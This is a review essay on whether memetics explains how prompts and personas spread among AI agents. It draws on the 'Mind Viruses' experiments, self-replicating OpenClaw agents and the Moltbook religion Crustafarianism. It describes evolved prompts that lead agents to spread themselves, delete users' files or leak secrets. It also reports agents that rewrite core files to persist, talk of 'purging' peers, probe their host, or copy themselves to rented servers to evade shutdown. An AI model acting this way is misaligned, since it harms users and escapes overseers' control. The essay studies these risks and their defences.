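Researchers could run a better test by borrowing a method from the study of chain letters, where harmless mistakes showed which letter came from which. They could add an odd but useless detail to a seed, such as an invented place name, and look for it in the manifestos and new seeds that result. If the detail turns up several conversations later, content from the seed is being copied, but if only the spirals turn up, the models are rebuilding the persona from what they learned in training.

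Some users plainly thought they benefited. Lopez found that many felt energised and hopeful, and believed they had an early part in something important. One reader suggested that people who think a chatbot is conscious may post its manifestos out of kindness, as they might help any other being in trouble. Lopez replied that good motives don't rule out parasitism. The citizens of Trier are an example. But a belief counts as a parasite in Boudry and Hofhuis's sense only if it spreads because of its effects on the people who hold it. If most users got the belief directly from GPT-4o, it was common because one product kept producing it.

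### Agents that could copy their own files

All of this still depended on users to copy and paste text. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from March 2026, considers what would happen without them. It concerns agents built with OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use tools, keep files and work through long tasks. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one such agent from another. The model may take up a terabyte, 20 million times as much, but the agent doesn't have to copy it because it can send requests to the model over the internet from anywhere.

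In the post's example, a user called Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself, a task that is not difficult for current models. While she sleeps, BobClaw rents a server with her account, installs OpenClaw, copies its personality files to the server and starts the new agent.

The post argues that problem solving and selection could then reinforce each other. If a host shuts down an agent's server, the agent may look for another. Agents can also change, since adding a line to a personality file makes a new variant, and the variants that spread best will become common. Computer viruses copy themselves easily but can't work out how to get around an obstacle, and the Spiral Personas needed people to spread them. An agent that could both copy itself and find ways around obstacles would come close to what Blackmore had in mind.

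Money would be the main constraint, because such agents would have to pay for servers and model requests. One reader explained why they might favour many cheap copies. A parent with enough cryptocurrency to buy 500 million tokens could give it all to one copy, or split it among 100 copies with enough for five million tokens each. If the parent splits the money, a thief who tricks one copy out of its share leaves the other 99 running.

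Readers raised several practical objections. Only the best models at the time could work unsupervised for long, and they were expensive. A reader who ran an OpenClaw agent found it so passive that it kept stopping to ask permission, and he doubted that a leading commercial model would go along with a scheme to spread itself. Agents often failed the tests that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A few companies supplied all the capable models and could refuse to serve agents that looked suspicious. Many evolutionary lineages also die out, as the post's author acknowledged in reply.

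Most of these objections concern conditions in March 2026. The reader with the passive agent expected his objection to lapse within six to nine months, once people could download models as good as the best of that spring and remove their safety training. Downloaded models would also bypass the companies. The point about extinction is more lasting, because being able to copy themselves doesn't guarantee that agents will each leave at least one working successor before their money runs out.

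An agent that studies its failures and rewrites its own files is designing its successor, much as VanArsdale thinks people improved chain letters on purpose. The more foresight the agent has, the less of the result is due to selection. In the BobClaw example, neither selection nor redesign is needed to explain the copying, because Alice asked for it. The personality files would be spreading themselves only if something in them led an agent to make copies that nobody had requested. The post proposes measuring this by giving agents a range of personalities and recording how often each one tries to copy itself, and whether it can.

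## Prompts evolved to spread between AI agents

BobClaw copied its files because its user asked it to, whereas a self-propagating prompt is a text that leads a language model to pass on the text, or its message, when no user has asked for that. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) evolved such prompts and measured how well they spread from agent to agent. The researchers, who all worked at Anthropic or held its fellowships, call any idea or goal a mind virus if the agents that adopt it then spread it. Dawkins used the phrase for beliefs he considered irrational, but their definition also covers harmless ideas such as concern for whales.

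Language models also repeat text for reasons that have little to do with its content, and earlier experiments help distinguish these reasons from persuasion.

### Copying that needs no persuasion

Small language models sometimes answer a prompt by repeating it. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to certain attention heads, the parts of a model that relate each word to earlier ones. These heads find where the same words occurred earlier and copy what came next. In tests, Google's Gemma model repeated all or much of the prompt in about 5 per cent of its replies. Switching off its 16 strongest copying heads stopped this entirely, while switching off 16 random heads made little difference, so the repetition depends less on the prompt's content than on these copying heads.

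Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models* (2024), repeatedly fed three small models their own replies. They counted a text as self-replicating if it came back at least four times at regular intervals. The smallest model, a version of Qwen, took a median of 13 steps to reach such a text, and TinyDolphin took 21. Mistral, the largest, took about 191 on average, because it kept making small changes such as "vital" for "essential". When Qwen and TinyDolphin worked on a shared pool of texts, their final versions differed by about two characters. One model always began with a space and the other always ended with a line break.

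Stenzel and colleagues thought their results fulfilled a prediction of meme theory, that some texts become established because they include a request to repeat them. But the repeated texts in their examples are mostly polite offers of help, which include no such request. TinyDolphin and Qwen both ended up making such offers after starting from random strings of letters and numbers. Successive replies are therefore alike largely because of the models' existing tendencies, just as Sperber's stars are alike because people already know how to draw a star.

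An older simulation, described in *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures* (Guttenberg and Rosa, 2021), came closer to memes. It had 1,024 small neural networks on a grid, exchanging messages of 30 binary symbols, so more than a billion different messages were possible. At each step, a network picked one of the messages it had recently received and sent one of its own, with a built-in tendency to repeat what it had picked. Occasionally it also chose a neighbour to reproduce, favouring those whose messages it had picked most often. The offspring inherited its parent's settings with a few random changes.

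In three runs, the most common message reached between 446 and 496 copies at once. When the researchers had networks choose neighbours at random, it reached 81 in one run and 21 in another. When the networks didn't evolve at all, no message had more than six copies. A message's content was therefore not enough to make it spread widely; the networks also had to evolve into good hosts.

This is similar to Blackmore's memetic drive, with the choice of neighbours in place of the choice of mates. The simulation shows that such a process can work, but only under a rule the researchers built in. Guttenberg and Rosa also gave some networks a separate task, controlling a simulated walker, and found that the messages neither helped nor hindered performance on it. The messages still affected their carriers, because networks that sent popular messages had more offspring. In Dennett's scheme, that would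 make those messages mutualists.

In 2024 several groups showed that prompts could copy themselves between AI systems, often helped by software that automatically stored incoming text. Papadopoulos and colleagues wanted to study spread without that automatic storage, so that a text would spread only if an agent adopted it and told another agent about it.

### Six agents on a coding project

In one set of experiments, six agents shared a workspace and could message one another. Five had programming tasks and a private memory file. The sixth could only send messages, and the researchers gave it a text that described a belief and told it to spread that belief. The beliefs concerned the welfare of whales or AI systems, the dominance of one country (China, the United States or Germany) and the supremacy of AI over humans.

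A language model, Kimi K2.5, produced the successful texts by rewriting a pool of candidates. The researchers tried each one on a team of agents and repeated the process with the best, usually for nine generations.

Just before the end of its session, each programming agent received a warning that it was about to lose its memory and could save whatever mattered to it. Another model then scored its memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. An agent that merely retold a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to do something like develop its own arguments or plan a conservation project. The test therefore measured whether an agent took up the message's cause, not whether it copied the message. An agent that passed on the message word for word and added nothing would have counted as uninfected, although a chain letter spreads best through people who copy it exactly.

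Harmful beliefs generally spread less than harmless ones. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B adopted the belief in AI supremacy, but those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. The harmless beliefs spread on all the models, although DeepSeek's agents failed to record the one about AI welfare in memory, apparently because they lacked the skill. Every belief spread less easily when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to convert the rest.

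Agents that adopted a new belief sometimes changed their behaviour substantially. A team of Haiku agents began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, although the agents had no e-mail. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy often altered files to make the belief persist, and they talked about "purging" fellow agents that had not joined them. In one of 20 trials, they also probed the system that hosted them.

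### Agents that forget each meeting

A text that travels through a large network must survive many such conversions. To study this, the researchers arranged meetings between pairs of agents, each with its own files and ten turns to act. They erased the conversation after each meeting, so an agent could carry a text to the next one only in its files. These included a core instruction file, modelled on OpenClaw's, which the agent could rewrite and which was added to its prompt every time it woke.

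At each stage, or "hop", the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings between infected agents and fresh ones, divided equally among the agents infected at the previous hop. As with chain letters, the text spreads only if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the share of meetings that lead to infection.

Besides beliefs, the researchers tested four texts that asked for an action, ranging from leaving a cryptocurrency advertisement in a file to deleting a user's files. They evolved versions of all four that spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. These versions usually presented the action as useful or meaningful, and the copying as a way to preserve something when agents lose their memory. Another text, meant to make agents reveal secrets, never spread on Haiku but had some success on Gemini.

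Infection rates dipped at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. In 88 per cent of infections, the agent had saved the text in its core instruction file. These agents infected their partner in 55 per cent of meetings, compared with 17 per cent for agents that had saved the text only in other files. By these figures, an infected agent passed on the text in about half of its meetings, so it would need to meet about two others for the text to keep spreading.

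Most of the gap came from agents that never properly raised the subject. This happened in 68 per cent of meetings when the text was in other files, against 23 per cent when it was in the core file. In the remaining meetings, the success rates were about 55 and 71 per cent respectively. The agents chose where to save the text, so those that kept it out of the core file may already have been less convinced. But the main reason so many didn't properly raise the subject is probably that an agent sees its core file whenever it wakes, whereas it has to open the other files and take their contents seriously.

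### Which agents resisted

In these paired meetings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune. Even when the researchers put an action text in its core file, it refused to spread the text, deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less so when its core file was otherwise blank. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5, so a model's capability was a poor predictor of its resistance.

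The comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers bred the texts on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so another model might resist only because nobody had adapted a text to it. That is unlikely to explain Sonnet's immunity, since attempts to breed even a harmless action text against it failed.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports tests on newer models. Its seed text infected at least one assistant in 78 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model. With GPT-5.6 Luna, chains of infection survived each hop about 71 per cent of the time, so half lasted two hops. With Kimi K2.6, the survival rate was 84 per cent, and half lasted four hops. In simulated groups of 30 agents, three seeds reached 60 to 80 per cent of those running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90 to 100 per cent of those running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two studies used different texts and arrangements, so their rates aren't comparable,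 but the newer results show that recent models aren't generally immune.

A brief warning reduced spread more than changing the model did. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the core file, describing mind viruses and asking agents to help stop them, the four action texts stopped spreading. Some agents even persuaded their infected partners to remove the text. The researchers bred more than 150 new texts to get past the warning on Haiku, but none spread beyond one hop. The texts seem to depend on a plain request to be passed on, because agents soon drop anything vaguer, but a forewarned agent can easily recognise such a request.

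This defence might not work against an influence that contains no request. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used apparently unrelated text to bias one agent towards a particular concept. The bias spread through a network of six agents, weakening but not disappearing. The agents passed on this tendency without passing on any particular text, so if the bias is a replicator at all, it is copied with low fidelity.

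The spread of the texts also depended on the agents' tasks, core files and setting. Agents with programming tasks spread the texts less, mainly because infected agents carried on with leftover work and didn't mention them. Agents with a blank core file were easier to infect, but a strong personality was no protection. One agent with a pirate persona took up a text and kept talking like a pirate. Agents were more suspicious when they believed they were meeting others through a social network.

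The researchers also built a private imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found posts that infected the first agent to read them, but the posts that agent then wrote infected no others. Agents blended what they read with other nearby posts. For example, an invitation to join a simple welcoming custom became a meditation on whether an agent is a thing or a process. The only partial success was a text that got agents to run a script that overwrote their core file, so an ordinary computer virus did much of the copying.

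Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that the threat is real but limited for now. Evolving a prompt takes effort and may fail, and an attacker who takes over one agent in a shared workspace can often reach the underlying computer without taking over the others. They expect the risk to grow if companies use networks of specialised agents in which only a few can be reached from outside.

### Texts that kept spreading after losing their message

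The chains most interesting for the history of memetics began with a belief. The researchers let these continue for up to ten hops, as long as an agent's files still held something it was likely to pass on, whatever the subject. They also asked the agents questions designed to reveal the original belief. In one question, a user mentioned plans to shut down some old AI agents and asked for advice.

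The researchers first tried the texts they had bred on the coding project. Two infected no agents. Three lasted ten hops, but the agents' answers showed little of the original belief. The researchers therefore bred the texts again in pairs of hops, scoring them on whether they spread and whether the belief survived, and then ran the new versions through longer chains.

In some of these chains the belief still faded, but the infection rate stayed the same. A text about AI rights became a custom of treating the next agent as if its mind were real. A text about American dominance became a reminder that agents depend on ordinary Linux software. A text about AI supremacy picked up phrases from the default instructions in OpenClaw's core file, and by the end it had an agent offering to write monitoring scripts.

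Cultural attraction explains these changes well. Each agent retold the message in its own words and combined it with instructions it already had, and the researchers noticed that the result was often easier for agents to accept. Selection also played a part, since versions that agents stopped passing on died out. But if the beliefs could disappear without slowing the spread, they weren't causing it, at least by the later hops. They were more like St Jude's name, which people copied because it was on the same page as the request for copies.

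A defender of memetics could answer that the real meme was the custom of passing something on, which survived. That may be right for the AI rights text, whose late versions still asked agents to do the same for others. It is less convincing for the offer to write monitoring scripts, which two idle agents might have discussed anyway. Running the same chain without a starting text would show how often agents produce such messages unprompted.

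The breeding also produced texts with instructions to copy all or part of the text exactly, which protected the belief they carried. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare them to a quine, a computer program whose output is its own source code. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its core file with the whole text. Haiku was less likely to do so, so the texts that succeeded with it relied on separate files. Some of the bred texts carried their belief mostly intact over many hops, but many others that had scored well in breeding did not.

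Dawkins had worried about fidelity because people change ideas as they pass them on. Here a text was copied more faithfully because it included a request for exact copying, much as the story about the young woman's faded chain letter encouraged readers to retype theirs. However, exact copying won partly because the researchers gave points for keeping the belief intact. In the ten-hop chains, where an agent needed only to have something to pass on, texts that had lost their belief spread just as well. Selection can favour exact copying when a change would spoil whatever makes a text succeed, but it does not favour exactness in general.

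*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a different pattern of loss in the newer models, where agents often kept the goal but reworded the instruction telling them to spread it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.98 for infection with the goal and 0.71 for full infection. The rewording evidently did little to hinder the spread, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of the models on which the text reached nearly every agent.

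### Where the mystical themes came from

The bred texts shared an odd style, whatever their subject. Many included talk of resonance and echoes, of consciousness that must persist, or of agents as "nodes" in a network. The Spiral Personas had used similar language, so one might suppose that such language is contagious and that selection favored it in both cases.

To test this, Papadopoulos and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 write new texts for every belief and action, without any selection. They did this with both the original breeding prompt and a reworded one that avoided hints such as references to memory loss. They then compared the new texts with bred ones that had spread well. The figures are the percentage of texts containing each theme.

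| Theme | Unselected, reworded prompt | Unselected, original prompt | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves or mirrors | 23 | 29 | 22 |
| Protocols | 99 | 85 | 93 |
| Consciousness or persistence | 53 | 96 | 99 |
| Invented technical language | 75 | 36 | 45 |
| Agents as "nodes" to be aligned | 85 | 86 | 79 |
| A coming unity | 45 | 50 | 14 |

Most themes were about as common before selection as after it. Consciousness rose from 53 to 96 per cent when the prompt contained the hints, a larger change than selection produced. Talk of a coming unity was much rarer in the selected texts, so if selection affected that theme, it made it less common.

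The style therefore comes largely from the model that wrote the texts. Most other models wrote in a similar way when the researchers gave them the same task. The exception was Llama 3.3, which mentioned consciousness or persistence in 1 per cent of its texts, compared with 27 to 55 per cent for the five others. Language models seem to associate contagious ideas with this kind of writing, perhaps because of their training data, though the researchers couldn't explain why.

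The themes could still help texts spread despite the equal frequencies. Selection needs variation, and if 96 per cent of texts already mention consciousness or persistence, few texts lack both themes. Kimi also rewrote the texts in every generation and could have put a theme back whenever it disappeared. A better test is to remove the themes from a successful text and see whether it still spreads.

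The researchers tried this in several ways. On the coding project, texts without the themes usually spread less, especially the harmful ones. Rewritten texts that kept two of the themes also spread less than the originals, but the drop was smaller, so the rewriting itself caused some of the decline. In the chains, most beliefs spread less after a rewrite, but the text about American dominance spread more. Some action texts spread more after a rewrite and others spread less. The researchers also bred new texts while telling Kimi to avoid the themes, and some of these spread well.

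In another experiment, the researchers identified a pattern of internal activity in two models, Gemma and Qwen, that distinguished themed texts from plain ones. They then strengthened this pattern while an agent with some passion, such as a love of books, decided what to do. The agent became more likely to send a message to another agent. This could mean that the themes make models more inclined to share, but the researchers acknowledged that the themed texts may also have contained stronger appeals to spread the idea. Together with the rewrites, the experiment suggests that the themes help texts spread somewhat, especially those with harmful ideas, but that a text can spread without them.

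### Breeding, design and natural selection

These experiments meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection, since the texts varied, some did better than others, and new versions resembled the ones they came from. But the researchers decided what counted as success, so the process was more like selective breeding than like the way a tune spreads. It also involved a good deal of design. When breeding texts for the chains, Kimi read full records of earlier meetings, looked for weaknesses in a text and tried to correct them, whereas genetic mutations are not attempts to fix a gene's weaknesses.

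In one case, design with hardly any selection did better than breeding. Kimi's breeding never produced a file-deleting text that spread on Haiku. The researchers then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write a single text, read the results and revise it until it worked, with no competing texts. Claude Code ran on a more capable model than Kimi, which may account for some of its success.

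The test closest to natural selection used longer chains in which only the agents altered the texts. The researchers started with the four action texts and ran 20 meetings at each of 20 hops. They kept only the core file between meetings, to make changes easier to follow. A version that infected more agents automatically got more of the next hop's meetings. As an invented example, suppose two versions start with ten meetings each, and one infects 60 per cent of the agents it reaches while the other infects 50 per cent. On average they infect six and five agents, so the better version gets 6/11, or about 55 per cent, of the next meetings. After ten hops it would have about 86 per cent. With only 20 meetings per hop, though, chance could easily eliminate it.

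All four texts lasted for 20 hops. Changed versions of two of them mostly died out, leaving copies identical to the original. The other two accumulated changes. One of these, the cryptocurrency advertisement, split into a group that stayed fairly close to the original and another that no longer resembled it. Some agents had added a growing list of those who had passed the text on, much as some readers of chain letters added dates. A few late versions included permission to alter the text, although the original instruction to copy it exactly had helped it spread.

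The researchers then tested versions from the last hop in 50 meetings each, and some infected more agents than the original did. They took this as evidence that selection can make such texts more infectious without anyone deliberately breeding them. The result is suggestive, but 50 meetings is a small sample. A version that really infects 60 per cent of agents could easily score from about 46 to 74 per cent, and when several versions are tested, the best score is probably partly luck. Repeating the test with only the best versions would show whether their advantage lasts.

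Even here, the changes weren't random. Agents understood what they were copying and sometimes explained why they had altered it, as the people who improved chain letters could have. The researchers also supplied the first texts, arranged every meeting and gave most of the agents nothing else to do. But in these last chains they set no score to aim for. A version's share of the next round depended only on how many agents had taken it up, and the agents gained nothing from carrying a cryptocurrency advertisement.

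## Moltbook: a religion and repeated posts on a network of AI agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues could not get their texts to spread through an imitation of Moltbook. The real Moltbook had far more agents, and no researcher arranged their interactions. It opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site much like Reddit, where only AI agents were supposed to post. The agents ran on OpenClaw, which prompted each one at intervals of four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to write.

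Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness, calling humanity obsolete and preaching a lobster-themed religion, Crustafarianism. Its founding post, on 29 January, announced that "The Church of Molt is open" and that 63 seats for prophets remained. News reports described the religion as the agents' own creation, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". If agents had invented a religion and passed it on among themselves, it would be a striking case for memetics, because its spread could not be attributed to parents or clergy.

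But people were heavily involved. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's supposed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

### Who started the religion

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate what agents did on their own from what people told them to do. The first version of the study covers 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments from 22,020 agents. Li reasoned that an agent should post at regular intervals if left on its schedule, and at irregular ones if its owner keeps prompting it.

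Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Suppose two agents each post every four hours on average. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores well over 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced.

Li then looked for the earliest post on each of six themes that had attracted attention: consciousness, Crustafarianism, hostility to humans, cryptocurrency, secret languages and the phrase "my human". Three of the first posters, including the founder of Crustafarianism, posted at irregular intervals. One fell between regular and irregular, and two had posted too little to classify. Because no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, Li concluded that people were behind most of what had gone viral.

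This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 26.5 per cent of the agents Li could classify counted as autonomous. If the four classifiable first posters were drawn at random from those agents, the chance that none was autonomous would be about 29 per cent (0.735 to the fourth power). Li's revised version, dated five days later, covers 226,938 posts and puts the autonomous share at 15.3 per cent, which raises that chance to 51 per cent.

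Timing also shows only when an agent posted, so it can't establish who had the idea. An owner can write a religion into an agent's personality file and leave the agent to preach it on schedule, while an agent that its owner prompts off schedule may still choose its own subject. Li had no posts of known authorship to test the method on, and in the revised version of the paper, 82 per cent of agents had posted too little to classify.

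The first version had some supporting evidence. Irregular agents were more likely to belong to Twitter accounts with no followers and posted more promotional material. But in the larger data set, Li found no significant link between timing and either the content of posts or the type of owner.

The main remaining check on the method was a shutdown. Moltbook went offline after Wiz's discovery, and owners had to reconnect their agents when it returned on 3 February. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. But the revised paper also says the opposite, that scheduled agents resumed before people returned to prompting theirs. Since owners had to reconnect both kinds of agent, the order of return may only reflect which owners were paying attention.

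Li also thought the founding post's absurd style was typical of a human author, but language models can easily write mock scripture. A person may well have founded Crustafarianism, but the study doesn't prove it.

### How fast human influence fades

According to the first version of the study, human influence halves every 0.65 levels of reply, where a reply to a post is one level down and a reply to that reply is two. At this rate, about 12 per cent of the influence would remain after two levels.

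But Li calculated the figure from message length. In threads started by human-influenced agents, the opening posts averaged 108 words and the replies two levels down averaged 19. In threads started by autonomous agents, the averages fell from 113 words to 22, although these threads should have had much less human influence to lose. The figure therefore describes how quickly replies get shorter, which doesn't show whether they endorse a creed or ignore it.

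The revised version separates human-influenced threads, at 0.58 levels, from autonomous ones, at 0.72. Li now interprets the decline as a "forgetting mechanism" in conversations between AI agents, but these figures still depend on word counts. To measure forgetting, researchers would have to check whether replies keep the ideas in the original post.

### Whether the religion was emergent

*Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, describes Crustafarianism as an "emergent religion" and lists it among the institutions that agents developed spontaneously within three to five days. Crustafarianism had five tenets, a lobster god named Lorb, and a theology that compared consciousness to moulting. The researchers also counted 50 communities on Moltbook devoted to religion.

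The disagreement with Li is smaller than the word "emergent" suggests, because Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents were really coordinating or just reproducing patterns from their training. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found groups of posts with phrases such as "eternal prompt" and "infinite context", and suggests that the religious language could come from the agents' prompts, coordination between them, or both.

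Even if a human founded Crustafarianism, it could still have spread from agent to agent. A person also wrote the first luck letter, which is a good example of a replicator because its readers copied it and sent it on.

Agents didn't need to copy most of the religion's imagery from one another. They ran on OpenClaw and posted on Moltbook, so claws and moulting were obvious themes. Some models also drift towards mystical talk without prompting, as the conversations between Claude models showed. But two agents are unlikely to independently invent the name Lorb or write the same five tenets. If agents were copying the religion, small changes in the wording of the tenets should pass from one agent to those that read its posts, as typing errors did in the St Jude letters.

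Agents on Moltbook may share a phrase without having learned it from one another. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found "my human" in about 9 per cent of messages from the site's first three and a half days, and thought it had emerged as a cultural norm. Li found a simpler explanation in Moltbook's instruction file for agents, which suggested topics for posts, including "share something you helped your human with today". Agents could have picked up the phrase by reading this file.

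It is also unclear whether any agent believed in the religion. The Astral Codex Ten post *Moltbook* describes the agents as "founding/pretending to found religions" and asks what would happen if one of these religions had a rule such as "No tool calls on the Sabbath". Stopping tool use every Sabbath would be better evidence of belief than only posting about Lorb.

### A third of messages were duplicates

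Holtz found that 34.1 per cent of the early messages were exact duplicates. (Li credits a similar figure to Lin and colleagues, but it appears to be Holtz's.) The most common message began "we are drowning in text" and appeared 2,623 times. An advertisement for a Trump-themed memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, appeared 2,050 times, and an offer to help agents make "a few buck" appeared 1,521 times. *Agents in the Wild*, which covered a longer period, found that 51.2 per cent of comments were duplicates, including one text that appeared 10,637 times. Posts were repeated less often, and 79.4 per cent of them were original.

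These copies have perfect fidelity, but their number doesn't show why anyone made them. If 2,000 agents read the memecoin advertisement and each decided to repost it, its content caused the copying. If one person's program posted it 2,000 times, the copies are more like the tax forms that an office prints. Selection also requires variants, and exact copies provide none.

Holtz looked for variants by comparing random pairs of distinct messages. Only 0.20 per cent of pairs shared more than half their combined vocabulary, so he concluded that agents repeated the popular texts word for word rather than adapting them. But this test could easily miss a successful idea. If 1,000 of the roughly 85,000 distinct messages were versions of one text, only about 0.014 per cent of random pairs would contain two of those versions. The similar pairs Holtz found would be enough for about 14 groups of versions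 that size. Grouping similar messages and checking which accounts posted them would be a better test.

### What happens when the promoters stop

A few accounts wrote much of what appeared on Moltbook. In Li's first data set, four accounts wrote 32.4 per cent of all comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributed all four to one operator, but reported in the revised version that their comments were unusually varied, which fits that explanation less well. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) analyses a later set of 11.25 million comments, more than half of which were on 0.16 per cent of posts. Most of these comments were short, formulaic replies from a handful of bots.

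Such accounts can make an idea look contagious when it isn't. Suppose that a promoter's bots make 100 posts a day, and each post leads other agents to write an average of 0.2 more. Those 100 posts lead to 20 others, which lead to four more, and so on. The total is

100 + 20 + 4 + … = 100/(1 − 0.2) = 125

An observer would see 125 posts a day and some real copying by independent agents, but if the bots stopped, the posts would almost disappear after a few rounds. As with chain letters, an idea can keep spreading without a promoter only if each copy leads to at least one more on average. An observer can tell whether it does from what happens after the promoter stops, but not from the total number of posts.

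Papadopoulos and colleagues used this test on posts from Moltbook up to 18 March 2026. They started with 1.4 million posts and discarded the roughly half that mentioned mbc-20, a token that spammers were promoting. They searched the rest for phrases such as "repost this" and "modify your soul", then had a language model judge the results. This left about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that seemed intended to spread something like a mind virus. To see whether any had spread, the researchers looked for other posts with the same links, unusual names or strings of ten words, or with a similar meaning.

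The most prominent repeated post was an invitation to post in a community called "askmoltys". Like the St Jude letter, it included instructions to copy it. Agents were supposed to add the full invitation to all their future posts and save the rule in memory. Some did. But seven accounts posting in a synchronised pattern wrote most of the posts, and activity soon died down when they stopped. The researchers found no sign that the agents who followed the instructions had persuaded any others.

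Crustafarianism was the only partial exception. One agent wrote most of the posts, but others kept posting briefly after that agent slowed down. One post contained a request that agents carry the "Clawspel" to other networks and a command for installing the church's software. The software replaced an agent's personality and memory files with the church's versions, so the agent didn't need to be persuaded of the doctrine. Even so, fewer than ten of the posts that included the command came from other agents.

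Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that probably no mind virus had succeeded on Moltbook. Their search was good at finding explicit requests, but it could have missed an idea that agents repeated just because it interested them. Public posts also don't show what agents saved in their private files.

Human interests explain much of the rest. People who advertise a memecoin hope to make money from it. The church had a website, and Papadopoulos and colleagues suspect that owners who took an interest in the church helped it spread. Those owners may have enjoyed the joke or the attention, so the church, like older religions, may have served the people who promoted it.

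Li reports that Crustafarianism fell from 0.51 per cent of posts before the shutdown to 0.18 per cent afterwards, and takes this as a sign that the religion depended on human effort. That may be right, but the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to the site's instructions, fell even more steeply, from 17.2 to 4.4 per cent. Both figures are shares of all posts, so an increase in other posts would also lower them.

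### Later studies of how phrases spread

*Form Without Function* (2026) found that in 85.6 per cent of 519,297 threads with comments, nobody replied to a comment. Comments and the posts above them also shared only 3.2 per cent of their combined vocabulary, which the paper takes as evidence that agents were responding to a post's place in their feed rather than its subject. But short comments score low on this measure even when they are on topic. If a post contains 200 different words and a comment contains 20, the overlap can be at most 10 per cent, even if every word of the comment comes from the post. The lack of replies doesn't rule out the spread of ideas either, because an agent can read a post and later write a new one elsewhere.

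Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for this kind of spread among 90,704 agents over about three weeks. They counted a "cascade" whenever at least two agents used the same string of two to five words, and treated the earliest post as its source. Most of the 10,323 cascades they identified were small and a few were enormous, but a similar pattern appeared in a model of Facebook posts where wording made no difference.

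In one of Yee and Koh's statistical models, agents were more likely to use a phrase the more often they had encountered it, up to about 22 exposures. The estimated chance rose from under 1 per cent with no exposure to about 9 per cent after ten. In another model, each additional exposure was associated with a 47 per cent lower rate of adoption. Yee and Koh interpret both results as diminishing returns, but the models' results conflict for the first few exposures. The second result could arise if the agents most inclined to use a phrase did so early, leaving mostly agents that would never use it.

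The bigger problem is that two agents can use the same two words without either copying the other. The Usenet study had this problem too, but it is worse on Moltbook because many agents share a model and a set of instructions. "My human" would count as a cascade whether agents learned it from one another or from the instruction file. Yee and Koh also had no record of which model each agent used. Since they matched exact words, they would have missed any ideas that agents rephrased.

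### Ideas that agents find useful

Chassang (2026) suggests in *Interactive Alignment* that the concept of memes fits the July 2026 attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face, in which agents passed beliefs and goals to newcomers on a shared message board. Chassang thinks that visible successes and access to resources helped some agents persuade others. The agents' own purposes may explain the spread just as well, since agents could have adopted methods because they seemed to work.

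Newcomers also accepted another agent's mistaken belief about how their work was being evaluated, so usefulness doesn't explain everything. They may have trusted the belief because it came with information they could use. The meme's-eye view would add something only if the belief spread because of its own content, even among agents that gained nothing else from listening.

A controlled experiment could check this. One proposal is for developers or independent organisations to test how readily models spread memes. They would introduce ideas into realistic groups of agents, such as businesses, research teams or copies of social networks, and record which ideas spread. If falsehoods or antisocial ideas spread, the model would not be safe to release. The testers could also give the same idea to agents whose tasks it would help and agents whose tasks it wouldn't, then remove the agent that introduced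 it. If the idea kept spreading only where it helped, its usefulness would be enough to explain its success.
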